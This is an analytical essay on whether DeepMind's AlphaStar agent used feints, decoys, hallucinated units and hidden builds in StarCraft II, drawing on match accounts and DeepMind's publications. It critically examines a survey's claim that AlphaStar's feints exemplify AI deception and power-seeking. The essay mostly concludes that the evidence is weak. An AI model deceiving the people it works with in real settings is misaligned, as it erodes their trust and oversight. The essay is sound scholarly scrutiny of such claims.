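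VICE also warns against reading much into individual moves. AlphaStar might issue useless move commands because it copied them from human games, or do something strange because other versions of itself had trouble defending against it. Either could explain why a few Stalkers walk towards a base and back again.

### Speed, precision and surprise

The people who watched game four closely pointed instead to AlphaStar's control of its units. MaNa said of human opponents that "they're not going to be microing these stalkers this nicely". The professional commentator RotterdaM noted that there were Stalkers to the upper left, the upper right and the south of MaNa's army at the same moment, and said that no human could control them all. A reporter on Team Liquid's website compared the flanking and the Blink control to those of bots that act at inhuman speed.

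This explains the result without any trick. Immortals beat Stalkers in a normal fight because the Stalkers die before they do enough damage. If nearly every wounded Stalker escapes and comes back, the usual comparison between the two armies no longer holds, and MaNa loses even though he knows where the enemy is and what it is doing. He had scouted well enough to build the right units, but he may have been wrong to expect them to work as they do against people.

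DeepMind disagreed, at least about the matches as a whole. Its January post concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions in overall strategy and unit control, rather than through faster clicking, quicker reactions or its view of the whole map. DeepMind cited AlphaStar's low average clicking speed, its reaction delay, and an agent with a camera that became almost as strong as the one without.

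This argument is not very convincing for game four. The average includes the quiet parts of a game, but game four depended on how much AlphaStar could do in a few seconds of fighting, and DeepMind acknowledged in its clarification that AlphaStar's bursts were sometimes faster than either professional's. DeepMind compared the two interfaces using its internal leaderboard, which estimated the agents' strength from games inside the league. The only camera agent that had played a professional by then had lost. Vinyals and colleagues later wrote that abilities such as seeing the whole map at once make older StarCraft bots hard to compare with humans and rule out certain strategies. Part of that criticism applies to the demonstration agents because they had a zoomed-out view.

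Precise control also reduces the value of a feint. In the invented example, the plain attack won 50% of games, and the diversion raised the overall win rate if the defenders left more than a third of the time. Suppose better control raises the win rate of the plain attack to 80%, and that of the attack with a diversion to 85% if the defenders leave and 70% if they stay. The diversion still lowers the win rate by ten points when the defenders stay, but it now adds only five points when they leave, down from twenty. It therefore helps overall only if the defenders leave more than two thirds of the time. An agent that wins most fights head-on has little to gain from feints, so training on wins would give it little reason to practise them. This argument is only about incentives, so a few feints copied from human games could have survived anyway.

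Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* gives AlphaStar's superhuman control as a reason to doubt that it out-thought its opponents. It also quotes the AI researcher Vanessa Volz, who said the professionals had trouble reacting to some of AlphaStar's strategies, such as making unusual numbers of Stalkers and workers, because they were unfamiliar with them. She said this made it unclear whether AlphaStar was out-thinking its opponents or "out-surprising" them.

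AlphaStar's Stalkers surprised MaNa without deceiving him. He could see them, and nothing about them gave a false impression of where they were or what they would do. He lacked experience against an opponent that used them so well. Much of the surprise would have worn off if he had played fifty games against the same agent, whereas a mixture of real and fake attacks would have stayed difficult however often he met it. He had little opportunity to adapt in a five-game series against several different agents, none of which he could study beforehand.

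Speed explains less about the ladder agents. On Battle.net, the Protoss agent averaged 205 actions per minute and never exceeded 621, while the human players averaged 234 and peaked at 1,814, according to Vinyals and colleagues. The human totals again include many wasted commands, but TLO thought the agents' control, though excellent and precise, was at a level a human could in theory reach.

The team also tested how the speed limit affected learning, in a smaller experiment with Protoss agents on one map. Agents with a tighter limit were weaker, as one would expect, but so were agents with a looser one. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the latter may have used their training to refine their control of units instead of learning varied strategies. If that is right, the fast demonstration agents were less likely than the ladder agents to learn anything as indirect as a feint, although the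 article that Park and colleagues cite for AlphaStar's feinting was about the demonstration agents. The ladder replays would be a better place to start looking for feints, because they show the same three final agents playing ninety games against human players, with a camera and under the limit.

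## Diversions used against AlphaStar: MaNa's live win and the ladder games

In the best-documented diversion involving AlphaStar, MaNa flew small raiding parties into the camera prototype's base during the live game of 24 January 2019. The prototype brought its whole army home each time, so the raids not only harassed the base but also pulled the army away from where it was needed.

### The course of the game

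In his opening for the live game, MaNa copied the December agents by building more workers than usual. He said afterwards that this had worked well, though he had not yet tried it against very good Protoss players.

AlphaStar raided MaNa's workers early with an Oracle, and MaNa answered with Adepts, light soldiers that kill workers quickly. In the thread under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a viewer who studied the replay thought that AlphaStar came out of this exchange with far more income and a more valuable army, and had "somewhat won" the game. Cal Jeffrey's *A human player finally beat DeepMind's AlphaStar AI at StarCraft II* also reports that AlphaStar started strongly, and places the start of the game about two hours and 31 minutes into the broadcast.

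Then AlphaStar marched on MaNa's base with a large army. The games columnist Shamus Young described what followed in The Escapist. MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base, where they could do some damage but were no serious threat. AlphaStar could have ignored them and continued its attack, but its entire army walked home. MaNa's units flew off as the army arrived and came back when it set out again.

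The raiders were two Immortals in a Warp Prism, a flying transport that can drop units and pick them up again. Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) says MaNa raided with Stalkers, which conflicts with viewers' accounts of the game. The mistake may come from the article's quote of the commentator Artosis, who described Stalkers "continually coming back and forth". He did not say whose Stalkers they were, and it was AlphaStar's army, mostly Stalkers, that was walking back and forth.

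Artosis also noted that an Observer, a cloaked flying scout, was following AlphaStar's army, and said that AlphaStar "either doesn't know or doesn't care" about it. The Observer gave MaNa a large advantage because he could see when the army left home and when it turned back, while AlphaStar lost sight of the Warp Prism whenever it flew into the fog.

MaNa used the time to build more Immortals and research better weapons. Two viewers disagree about how far his upgrades had progressed, but both say AlphaStar had none. One of them counted three bases for AlphaStar against MaNa's two, so it still had the stronger economy, but it was spending its resources on basic units. When MaNa finally attacked near AlphaStar's second base, the viewer who had studied the replay found its response very indecisive. The Immortals won him the fight and the game.

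None of these accounts counts the raids or gives the minute of each one, but they agree that the army went home repeatedly.

### Did MaNa intend it?

MaNa had never played this agent, and Warp Prism raids are an ordinary part of Protoss play, so he needed no special plan to try one. Jeffrey and Young both wrote that he spotted the weakness and exploited it. Artosis interpreted the raids the same way during the game, and said that MaNa could gain an advantage if he could "continue to lure AlphaStar back".

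MaNa's first raid was probably routine and the later ones deliberate diversions. After one or two raids, he had seen AlphaStar's whole army return to defend against two Immortals, and he could use his Observer to see when to try again. A professional is unlikely to have missed the pattern. He may also have prepared something like it beforehand, since he had already lost five games to AlphaStar and knew a good deal about how it played. The written accounts do not quote him on this, though his own stream about the matches may cover it.

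A poster in the same Team Liquid thread, who had watched a video of MaNa discussing the games, wrote that MaNa said the Immortal drop did not win him the live game. This second-hand account does not settle what he intended, but it suggests that he gave the raids less credit than the commentators and columnists did.

In its account of the December series, which MaNa lost, DeepMind quotes his remark about how much his play relies on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. The remark helps explain that loss, though it seems to describe his live win in January. The December agents did not react as people do, so his usual methods failed. In January he found a reaction he could force, although few good human players would have reacted that way.

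### Why the army kept going home

Bringing the army home to meet a raid is often reasonable. Readers commenting on Young's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision* (2019), the blog post that accompanied his column, pointed out that two raiders may be the front of a much larger force still hidden by the fog. A player who waits to find out may lose the base. The returning army also kills any raiders on foot. This response fails against raiders that can fly away, and the failure gets worse each time the opponent repeats the raid.

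MaNa was therefore playing against an opponent whose defenders almost always left. In the earlier invented example of a feint, a diversion was worthwhile if the defenders left more than a third of the time. If they leave nearly every time, the attacker takes little risk.

Observers have put forward several explanations for why AlphaStar had this habit, and for why it lost.

AI Impacts notes that the camera prototype trained for seven days, about as long as the agents that beat TLO and half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's training games, the agents that faced MaNa beat those that faced TLO 94% of the time, so another week could make a large difference. But the comparison probably makes the prototype look weaker than it was. DeepMind trained it against the existing league, so it had strong opponents from the start, whereas TLO's agents had trained while the league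 was still young.

The prototype had a high rating on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, but Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports that DeepMind had no opportunity to test it against a professional before the broadcast. An agent can have a high rating despite a serious weakness if none of its rivals exploits that weakness.

AI Impacts considers the camera one of the two most likely causes, along with short training. The prototype seemed less able than the December agents to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. It had to remember what was happening off camera, which the December agents could see. In the fourth December game, an agent without a camera had fought MaNa with three groups of Stalkers at once.

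One viewer objected that AlphaStar clearly noticed the Warp Prism, because its whole army moved in response. The viewer thought the agent had misunderstood the situation and better vision would not have helped. The army's response rules out the simplest camera explanation, that AlphaStar overlooked the raids. But the camera could still have made it harder to leave six Stalkers at home while controlling the rest elsewhere, in which case training may have favoured keeping the army together. The viewer who studied the replay noticed that AlphaStar did not split its Stalkers even when it had the Warp Prism cornered in its main base, where they were all close together, which suggests a habit rather than a limit of its view.

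Good human players raid constantly, but they rarely repeat a raid in this way, because a good opponent leaves a few defenders at home after the first one. The human replays that AlphaStar imitated would therefore contain few examples of the trick or of how to counter it. Young suggested that some agents in the league may have tried it, lost anyway and died out, and that the others may then have forgotten how to defend against it.

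DeepMind designed the league to prevent this kind of forgetting. Silver said after the broadcast that the league kept old versions of each agent as opponents and matched current agents against them in proportion to how often the old versions won. If the current agents had forgotten how to stop an old raider, it would have started to win and they would have faced it more often. More likely, no agent ever learned to raid as MaNa did. AI Impacts points out that outsiders cannot check this, since they have not seen the training games. The December agents may have had the same gap, in which case MaNa could have beaten them the same way had he found it sooner.

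MaNa emphasised that AlphaStar had the wrong units. Asked about its worst quality, he named its "stubbornness to tech up", meaning its reluctance to invest in more advanced units, and said that relying on basic units had finally failed in the live game. AlphaStar's Blink Stalkers had beaten Immortals in December, but one viewer pointed out that it had no large group of Stalkers this time, and another thought its control was noticeably worse.

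AlphaStar also lacked a good answer to the Warp Prism. Stalkers can shoot aircraft but have to walk, while the Warp Prism could fly over cliffs. Phoenixes, fast aircraft that attack other aircraft, could have chased it, and Protoss players build them at the same structure as Oracles. The viewer who studied the replay complained that AlphaStar had ordered a second Oracle during the raids.

These explanations are largely compatible. The gap in training best explains why AlphaStar's army kept returning home, though the camera may have contributed, and the choice of units explains why AlphaStar lost the final battle. The raids probably kept AlphaStar from attacking while it was ahead, which gave MaNa time to build the army that beat it. This fits his reported remark that the drop did not win him the game. But Silver said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter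 training or the opponents met in training, and one game is not enough to decide between them. DeepMind could have tested this by letting MaNa repeat the raids against agents with and without a camera, but it published no such games.

### Could the ladder agents be diverted?

DeepMind trained the ladder agents for longer, in a league that included exploiters. If the main agents had still sent their whole army home for every small raid, an exploiter would have had a good chance of discovering this weakness and using it to win.

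The strongest testimony about these agents comes from TLO, a professional player, who said that AlphaStar did not always catch everything when he did several things at once. The remark is from a statement that Vinyals and colleagues included in their paper to support their claim that the limits on the agents were fair.

This weakness differs from the one MaNa exploited. The camera prototype overreacted to every raid, while the agents TLO described sometimes missed an attack. A player can use both weaknesses in the same way, by attacking in one place to get something done in another. But TLO did not say that AlphaStar sent its army to the wrong base, so his remark is good evidence that a player could divide its attention and only weak evidence that its army was still easy to lure. As an adviser on the limits, he also had some reason to describe the agent as fallible in human ways.

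AI Impacts looked at replays that players posted during the test because they believed they had met AlphaStar. In these games, the supposed agents blocked themselves into their own base with buildings and stuck with failing plans. They also crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit. This mistake is the closest to the one MaNa exploited, because an opponent could use a single unit as bait. AI Impacts interpreted the games as a sign that the agents tended not to learn defences against this kind of exploit, but could not say whether the cause was short training or a more fundamental problem. The forum poster who complained about a long ladder game described something similar, with AlphaStar repeatedly falling for the same trap.

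The ladder games that players posted are a biased sample. Players had more reason to post a game in which AlphaStar did something ridiculous than one in which it played well. They also recognised AlphaStar partly by its odd behaviour, so its more ordinary games were easier to miss. Since DeepMind took more care to disguise the final test, the posted games probably come mostly from the earlier agents. The streamer Lowko became suspicious during a game that he went on to win, but he confirmed that his opponent was AlphaStar only afterwards, from the replay.

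The main limit of the ladder test as evidence is that it did not measure how well the agents would do against one player who had studied them and could keep using the same trick.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certain raid always beats the Protoss agent but only one opponent in twenty tries it. Over 30 games, the agent would lose an average of 1.5 games to the raid, too few to affect its rating much. There would also be about a one in five chance (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21) that nobody tried it. But a player who knew about the raid could use it to win every game.

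Repeating a trick against the agents would have been especially revealing because they did not learn between games. Vinyals said in January that he wanted a later version to adapt to new opponents instead of playing with "frozen" weights. A human professional who lost to a trick would soon have an answer, but an agent with frozen weights could lose to it indefinitely.

David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs an annual StarCraft AI tournament and reviewed the *Nature* paper, said in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that some people could probably still beat AlphaStar despite its ladder result. He compared the professionals it had beaten to "benchwarmers in the NBA". His main reason for doubt was that people adapt to new maps much faster than AlphaStar, which had to train on each one, so this does not bear directly on diversions.

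The published ladder games could still show whether the habit survived, and the 29 that the final agents did not win would be the most useful. For each raid on AlphaStar's workers, a viewer could note how much of its army came back, what that army had been doing, and whether a second raid in the same game got the same response. The human players in those games also had to deal with raids, so their responses could serve as a comparison. The viewer would have to leave out the supervised agent's games, because that agent never trained against rivals that punished its mistakes.

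## Decoys: sacrificed Oracles and hallucinated units

An opponent on the ladder lured a suspected AlphaStar agent into a bottleneck by using a lone unit as a decoy. There is much less evidence that AlphaStar used decoys itself.

A decoy misleads the opponent about what it is, or draws the opponent's fire or attention. For example, a player can fly an empty transport towards a base. The defender cannot see whether it carries units, so he may bring his army home to meet a landing that does not happen.

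Drawing fire and attention is a loose criterion for a decoy, because every unit in a battle draws some fire. It helps to ask what the opponent would have done if he had known everything. A defender who knew that the transport was empty would ignore it, and the trick would gain nothing. A sacrifice gives up a unit for a real gain and can work even on an opponent who understands it, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force checkmate while both players can see every piece.

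Losing a unit does not show whether it was a decoy or a sacrifice, because a player may lose a decoy, and a sacrificed unit may happen to mislead the opponent.

### The two Oracles

The closest example of a decoy that DeepMind documented comes from the league that produced the demonstration agents. DeepMind wrote in its January post that, as training progressed, agents gave up risky early attacks and found other strategies, including "sacrificing two Oracles to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy". Oracles are fast Protoss aircraft that kill workers quickly but cannot shoot other aircraft.

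Suppose, with invented numbers, that two Oracles cost as much as twelve workers and kill nine before the defenders shoot them down. The Oracles cost more than the workers they killed, but the defender also loses the resources those workers would have gathered. If each would have gathered its own price before the defender could replace it, the raid has cost the defender the equivalent of eighteen workers. The surviving workers also lose gathering time while they run away. The attacker comes out ahead and may win a few minutes later with a larger army.

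The attack can succeed without deceiving the defender. He can see both Oracles, know exactly what they are for and still lose the workers because he has too few anti-air defenses nearby. This is harassment, and it is also a sacrifice because the attacker is willing to lose the Oracles.

The Oracle attack would have been more than a raid if it had also misled the opponent about something important. The Oracles might have pulled an army home while the main attack landed elsewhere, which would make them part of a feint. Or the opponent might have taken two Oracles as the start of an air force and built anti-air defences when the attacker had already switched to ground troops, which would make them decoys for a fleet that did not exist. DeepMind describes neither case and names workers and the economy as the target, which fits an ordinary raid.

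Even the word "sacrificing" is partly an interpretation. The main reward did not penalize lost units, so an agent would learn to sacrifice Oracles whenever that raised its chance of winning, but it could also lose them through poor control. If the agent had one of the league's extra objectives to build more of some unit, it may have had Oracles to spare. DeepMind does not say which agent used the strategy or how often, and without the league's games, outsiders cannot check how the opponents reacted.

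The camera prototype's early Oracle raid on MaNa's workers in the live game was of the same kind, and the accounts of it mention no trick. A reader commenting on the comparison by AI Impacts wrote that the agent later followed MaNa's Warp Prism around with three Oracles, although they could not hurt it. The commenter took this as a mistake. That is much more likely than a bluff to scare the transport away, since MaNa knows what an Oracle can shoot at and the agent dealt badly with the Warp Prism's raids.

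### How Hallucination works

Protoss players can make decoys with the Sentry, an early support unit that fights poorly and costs a lot of gas, the scarcer of the game's two resources. Its Hallucination ability creates temporary false copies of Protoss units. According to the fan-written StarCraft Wiki, each use produces two copies of a basic soldier, four of a worker or one of anything else. Players can even copy units they don't yet have the technology to build, except Dark Templars.

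A hallucinated unit looks real to the opponent and has as many hit points as a real one, but it deals no damage and takes double, so it absorbs half as much fire. Basic soldiers come in pairs, so one use of the ability creates two Stalkers, which together absorb about as much fire as one real Stalker. Immortals come one at a time, so one use absorbs only half as much fire as a real Immortal.

If a player adds two hallucinated Stalkers to eight real ones, an opponent who picks targets at random will aim a fifth of his first shots at units that can't hurt him. Blizzard evidently expected players to use hallucinations this way, since StarCraft II gives an award for absorbing 1,000 damage with them in a single game.

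The copies may be more useful before the fight than during it. An opponent who would attack eight Stalkers might retreat from ten, giving the player time or ground without a fight. By the test above, this use is a decoy in the full sense, because it would achieve nothing against an opponent who knew which two Stalkers were false.

The StarCraft Wiki lists three Protoss means of exposing hallucinations: the Observer, the Photon Cannon and the Oracle's Revelation ability. These means of detection are common in games between two Protoss players. In the live game, MaNa's Observer would have exposed any hallucinated units marching with AlphaStar's army, so AlphaStar had little opportunity to use them.

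Players also use Hallucination to scout, not just to create decoys. Liquipedia, Team Liquid's encyclopedia of competitive games, recommends copying a Phoenix or another fast unit, which can fly over the enemy base and show its owner what is there. Spawning Tool, a site that collects build orders, lists one that makes an early Sentry for this purpose. The build spends heavily on technology and leaves few soldiers at home, so the player needs to know early whether an attack is coming.

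An opponent who sees a hallucinated Phoenix usually guesses that it is fake, but it can still scout. It acts as a decoy only if the opponent believes it is real and starts preparing for real Phoenixes. A replay of AlphaStar sending one across the map would therefore be evidence of scouting, but very weak evidence of deception.

Zerg players have a related tool, the Changeling. Overseers can create this small creature, which takes on the appearance of an enemy soldier and, according to Liquipedia, can walk through the opponent's base or follow an army. Its disguise fits the first half of the definition of a decoy, but its purpose is again scouting. Terran has no equivalent of either tool.

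### What AlphaStar could tell about a copy

According to the list of inputs that Vinyals and colleagues published, the ladder agents received a set of attributes for each unit in an observation, including whether it was a hallucination, whether it was invisible and whether it was inside a transport.

The game almost certainly did not set this marker for enemy hallucinations as soon as they came into view. Doing so could have ruined every decoy aimed at AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues state that the interface hid whatever it would hide from a human player. People can tell their own hallucinations from real units, but they need a detector to recognise the enemy's. If the rule held here, the marker identified AlphaStar's own hallucinations and those enemy ones that a detector had exposed. The paper explains how the rule applied to cloaked units and to units off camera, but not to hallucinations,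 so this is an inference, though a safe one.

The agents may still have been harder to fool than people. They received the exact health of every enemy unit on camera, and a hallucinated copy loses health twice as fast as a real unit when hit. A person could hardly notice this in the middle of a battle, but a network might learn to, and then stop shooting at the copies after the first few hits. Nobody has published a test of whether AlphaStar learned this.

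For the demonstration agents, DeepMind published too little about the input to show whether it marked hallucinations at all.

### Did AlphaStar use Hallucination?

No published source documents a game in which AlphaStar used hallucinated units. DeepMind's January post does not mention hallucinations, and the *Nature* paper mentions them only in the list of inputs. A search of the written commentary, including the match report and discussion threads on Team Liquid's site and the comments on AI Impacts' comparison, found no example either, whether for scouting or to draw fire. Spoken commentary on videos of AlphaStar's games may contain one.

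The agents could probably create hallucinated units. Vinyals and colleagues report that the supervised agents could build every unit in the game, which for Protoss includes the Sentry, the unit that casts Hallucination. But a Sentry in a replay would be weak evidence of hallucination, because players also build Sentries to block passages with force fields and to shield nearby units from part of the damage of ranged attacks.

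Training gave the agents reasons both for and against learning to use hallucinated armies as decoys. The human replays they imitated must contain many hallucinated scouts, a standard use of the Sentry, but fewer hallucinated armies. League training then reinforced whatever won games. Rivals that judged the odds of a battle as well as AlphaStar reportedly did would be good targets for a false army, because an agent that retreats from ten Stalkers will also retreat from eight Stalkers and two convincing copies.

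On the other hand, the agent has to spend scarce gas on a Sentry, which is a weak fighter, then use the ability at the right moment and keep the copies where the enemy will see them. Each step alone makes the agent slightly worse off, the problem Vinyals and colleagues describe for aircraft. Training rewarded agents for matching the units and buildings in human games, so it could have encouraged them to build Sentries. The paper also lists "effects" among the things matched, but does not explain whether a hallucination counted as one. In any case, the reward was for having something present in the game, and would not have taught an agent to place a copy where it misled anyone.

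Scouting with a hallucinated unit is also useful only to an agent that acts on what it sees, so AlphaStar's weak scouting makes it less likely that it used many hallucinated Phoenixes.

These considerations don't settle the question, but the replays could. Hallucination is much easier to look for than a feint because it requires a specific command, and replay files record commands. A short program could list every use. Only Protoss games matter, which leaves 120 of the 360 ladder games and the 11 games against TLO and MaNa. A viewer would then need to watch only the minutes after each use. A copy that flew alone into the enemy base was a scout. A copy that stood among real units during a battle drew fire or was meant to, and the opponent's view of the replay would show whether he shot at it.

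Other decoys, such as an empty transport or a lone soldier left out as bait, would take longer to find because they involve no special command. A viewer would have to watch whole games and would be as unsure of AlphaStar's purpose as with feints. The same replays could also show whether AlphaStar fell for hallucinated units made by its Protoss opponents on the ladder, some of whom surely built Sentries.

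### The comparison with model tanks

The survey by Park and colleagues could easily give the impression that AlphaStar used decoys. In a passage on how future AI systems might gain power over people, the survey says that deception is useful in war and gives the example of Iraq's decoys and model tanks in the First Gulf War, which it calls analogous to AlphaStar's feints.

This is an analogy and doesn't describe an actual game. The cited source, Jon Latimer's book *Deception in War*, supports only the half about Iraq. The half about AlphaStar depends on the earlier claim that it feinted.

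The analogy is also loose. A model tank is a decoy that cannot fire and works when the enemy bombs it. The closest thing in StarCraft is a hallucinated copy, which Park and colleagues do not mention. A defender who recognizes a model tank can safely ignore it, but a feint uses real soldiers, so a defender who sees through it may still have to leave some troops behind.

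## Hidden builds: concealed technology and surprise openings

A hidden build keeps a building or technology out of the opponent's sight until it matters, whereas a decoy shows the opponent something misleading.

Players can also catch an opponent unprepared without hiding anything. A Protoss player planning a Dark Templar attack conceals the Dark Shrine if he builds it in a far corner of the map, where scouts have no reason to go. If he builds it in the usual place in his main base and the enemy scout happens to leave a few seconds too early, the building is only unscouted. An opponent who sees every building can still lose to an unfamiliar strategy because he doesn't know how to answer it.

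Viewers can usually tell these situations apart from a replay, which shows where the building stood and what the opponent saw. This is harder when players kill scouts and block the entrances to their bases for safety, because doing so also hides whatever they build inside.

### The early rushes

In the league that produced the demonstration agents, early agents favoured what DeepMind called "cheesy" strategies, such as rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Players use "cheese" to mean a risky plan that beats an unprepared opponent but usually fails against a prepared one. Later agents discarded these rushes.

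Players normally build Photon Cannons to defend their own bases. In a cannon rush, a worker enters the opponent's base, builds a Pylon (the structure that powers other Protoss buildings) in a quiet corner, and adds cannons next to it. An unfinished cannon cannot shoot, so a few enemy workers can destroy it, but once finished it kills workers that come near and protects the next cannon during construction. The rush therefore works only if the defender overlooks that corner for a short time. He can also anticipate the rush if he scouts the attacker's base and finds an early Forge (the building that unlocks cannons) and few or no soldiers.

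A Dark Templar rush depends on the defender having no detector when the invisible soldiers arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wins 90% of games against opponents without a detector and 20% against those who have one, while an ordinary plan wins 50%. If a share q of opponents has a detector in time, the rush wins

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q

and is better than the ordinary plan as long as q is below about 57%. Agents that keep losing to Dark Templars learn to have detectors, q rises past that point, and the rush dies out. DeepMind's account fits this, since it says that new agents found counter-strategies to the earlier ones, but it does not explain how they countered either rush.

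An agent can prepare for Dark Templars without scouting by building a detector in every game. Viewers noticed that AlphaStar built a great many Observers, which both scout and detect, in one of its games against TLO, and one suggested that it was guarding against invisible units. The league would have encouraged this precaution because it kept old agents as opponents, so an agent that stopped building detectors would probably have started losing to an old agent that rushed Dark Templars.

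The early league may have favored rushes of all kinds because they end the game quickly. An agent then has to get far fewer actions right, and the result comes soon after the decisions that caused it. Vinyals said in January 2019 that imitating human games had so far been the only way to keep agents from being drawn to early attacks. One of his examples was the worker rush, in which a player sends his workers to fight at the start of the game. A worker rush hides very little, so the early rushes do not show that agents had learned the value of secrecy.

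### How human openings entered the training

DeepMind trained the ladder agents in a way that kept them practising openings they might otherwise have abandoned. During imitation, the network had already received a summary of a human player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It consists of a build order 20 items long and the cumulative statistics, a tally of the units, buildings, upgrades and effects in the game. During league training, the team drew a z at random from the human data, gave it to a main agent and rewarded the agent for following it.

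The build-order reward used the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. If the human built a Pylon, a Gateway, a Forge and a Photon Cannon, and the agent built the same things without the Forge, the distance would be one, though the game would not allow that build. For the cumulative statistics, the team used the Hamming distance, which counts the entries where two records differ. An agent that never built a Dark Shrine when the human did would lose a little reward for that entry.

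Each type of reward was active only a quarter of the time, so an agent could often depart from z without losing that reward. In other training games the agents received no z and could choose their own strategy. The team had prepared the network for this during imitation learning by blanking out z in 10% of cases.

Throughout training, a penalty discouraged each agent from departing from the probabilities that the supervised agent gave to each possible action. An action includes its target, so the penalty also covered where an agent put its buildings. The paper describes z, by contrast, as a record of what a player built and does not mention positions.

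Both devices made the agents stronger. In an experiment with Protoss agents on one map, agents that only started from the imitating network reached a rating of 1,020 on the team's internal scale. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding z as well raised it to 1,540. By the paper's formula, the last gap of 140 points means the stronger agent would win about six games in ten.

DeepMind's test strategies show that z could specify an opening that depends on surprise. To create opponents that the league had never met, the team fixed z to hand-picked strategies, including a cannon rush. The build order "Pylon, Forge, Photon Cannon" doesn't specify that the cannons belong in the enemy's base. But a network that has imitated many human games with such openings can learn that players who build in this order often build near the opponent. It would then have learned where to hide the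 cannons from imitation, and z would only prompt it to use that knowledge.

This also suggests that a ladder agent that hid a building had learned to do so from people, because it would rarely have tried a spot that humans never use. The penalty alone would not have kept it from inventing a hiding place, since an unusual position for one building affects only a few of the thousands of actions in a game.

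In the Battle.net tests, DeepMind did not instruct the agents to follow an opening or copy a particular human, so a hidden build in those games would be the agent's own choice among the habits it learned in training.

DeepMind's January post does not mention z, so the demonstration agents may have trained without it. Silver said at the time that they did have the second kind of penalty, which kept them trying humanlike behaviour and made unlikely strategies easier to discover.

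### The fifth game against MaNa

The best candidate for a concealed building in the demonstration games is in the last of the five games MaNa lost in December. According to a viewer who watched the replay several times, AlphaStar built a Robotics Facility, which produces Immortals, and a Stargate, which produces aircraft, close to MaNa's base. Players call such buildings proxies.

The viewer thought that AlphaStar had misled MaNa in two other ways. Its first buildings at home stood on low ground outside the main base, which suggested to him that it was about to expand peacefully. It also put a single Pylon in plain view in MaNa's base, and MaNa sent two Stalkers to destroy it while AlphaStar prepared its attack elsewhere. AlphaStar then supported its first soldiers with Shield Batteries, which restore the shields of nearby units, and a Phoenix from the forward Stargate stopped MaNa from using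 a Warp Prism. A second viewer agreed that the Pylon was meant to distract MaNa, and both believed that the proxy had surprised him.

If they are right, the game contains both a hidden build and a decoy. The Pylon probably qualifies as a decoy, since a fully informed MaNa would have sent his Stalkers to the proxy buildings first. But neither viewer's account is strong evidence of AlphaStar's purpose. The one who studied the replay put his own level at barely Platinum and conceded that the moves could be random noise.

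Besides concealment, proxies offer speed, because soldiers and reinforcements made next to the enemy base reach the fight sooner. A player would want this even against an opponent who could see the whole map, though he would then have to defend the buildings. A proxy's exact position is therefore better evidence of concealment than the mere fact that it was built near the enemy. If AlphaStar had a choice of sites equally close to MaNa and took the one his units were least likely to pass, this would suggest concealment. The viewer called the Stargate's position aggressive but did not say that it was out of the way.

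MaNa also had some warning. The viewer says that MaNa's scout saw all of AlphaStar's home base and that he should have suspected a proxy, because a player with too few buildings at home has usually put the others elsewhere. The replay would show when MaNa first saw the Robotics Facility and whether he had looked for it. Its position mattered if he looked and missed it, but if he didn't look, his surprise owed more to how he read AlphaStar's base, or to the Pylon.

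The same viewer called the build new and creative. Human players had already built Robotics Facilities and Stargates near enemy bases, so only the combination could have been new. He also asked DeepMind why the broadcast had left the game out. The omission would explain why professional commentary on this game is harder to find than on the fourth.

### Cancelled buildings and invisible traps

Vinyals gave the clearest official statement on the subject in January 2019. A member of the public asked whether agents had ever deceived an opponent, for instance by hiding buildings or cancelling something after a scout had seen it. Vinyals replied that the team had seen agents build and then cancel buildings when scouted, but that it would be hard to know why AlphaStar did it.

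Cancelling a building after the opponent has scouted it could be a trick. The opponent's snapshot of the building stays until he looks there again, so he may spend resources defending against something that no longer exists. The agent gets back three quarters of what it spent on the building.

An agent might also cancel a Dark Shrine that the opponent has discovered simply to recover most of the minerals and gas spent on it, which makes sense even if the opponent sees the cancellation. This would still mean that the agent had learned to treat being seen as a change in its situation, which is closer to understanding concealment than placing a building in an odd corner is. It might also cancel because the scout was attacking the building, or because players in the human replays cancelled in similar situations.

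Replay viewers could check what the agent built next. Spending the money on a different technology would fit either reading. But repeatedly starting and cancelling a building it never seemed to need, always in front of a scout, would be hard to explain except as a bluff or a copied habit. Vinyals did not name a game, so it is unclear whether this happened against TLO or MaNa or only in training.

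He also said that a few agents used Stasis Wards, which are traps that an Oracle places on the ground to freeze enemy units that come close. The game automatically makes the wards invisible to an opponent without a detector, so the agent's contribution is to place them where the enemy will walk.

### Ladder games

Neither the *Nature* paper nor DeepMind's October post describes a ladder game in which AlphaStar hid a building. The professional player Kelazhur called AlphaStar's gameplay "unimaginably unusual" but gave no example of an opening.

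The closest documented behaviour is defensive. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, an October 2019 interview, TLO showed the reporter a match in which AlphaStar had walled off its base with buildings, left a planned gap and plugged it with a single unit. When the reporter asked whether this came from the exploiters, Vinyals credited ordinary reinforcement learning but especially the exploiters, because one of them would be likely to sneak through an imperfect wall.

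A plugged wall also keeps out scouting workers, so whatever AlphaStar built behind it was harder to find. Vinyals explained the plugging as protection against enemy units getting in and did not mention concealment. AlphaStar would have gained the secrecy even if training had rewarded only the protection.

As with Hallucination, a short program could search the ladder replays and list all the buildings that each final agent placed far from its own bases, and all technology buildings that the opponent never saw before they mattered. The human replays give a baseline for where people put the same buildings. A Dark Shrine in an ordinary spot that the opponent failed to scout would then count as unscouted rather than concealed. With 30 games per final agent, rare openings might appear once or twice, if at all.

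### When the opponent did the hiding

AlphaStar faced hidden builds at least in training, where the early cannon and Dark Templar rushers played against other agents in their league. In DeepMind's tests, the ladder agents faced the cannon rush among other strategies, and their improving results suggest that an unfamiliar opening did not easily beat them. The paper does not report results against the cannon rush separately, or whether the agents found the cannons early or survived them late.

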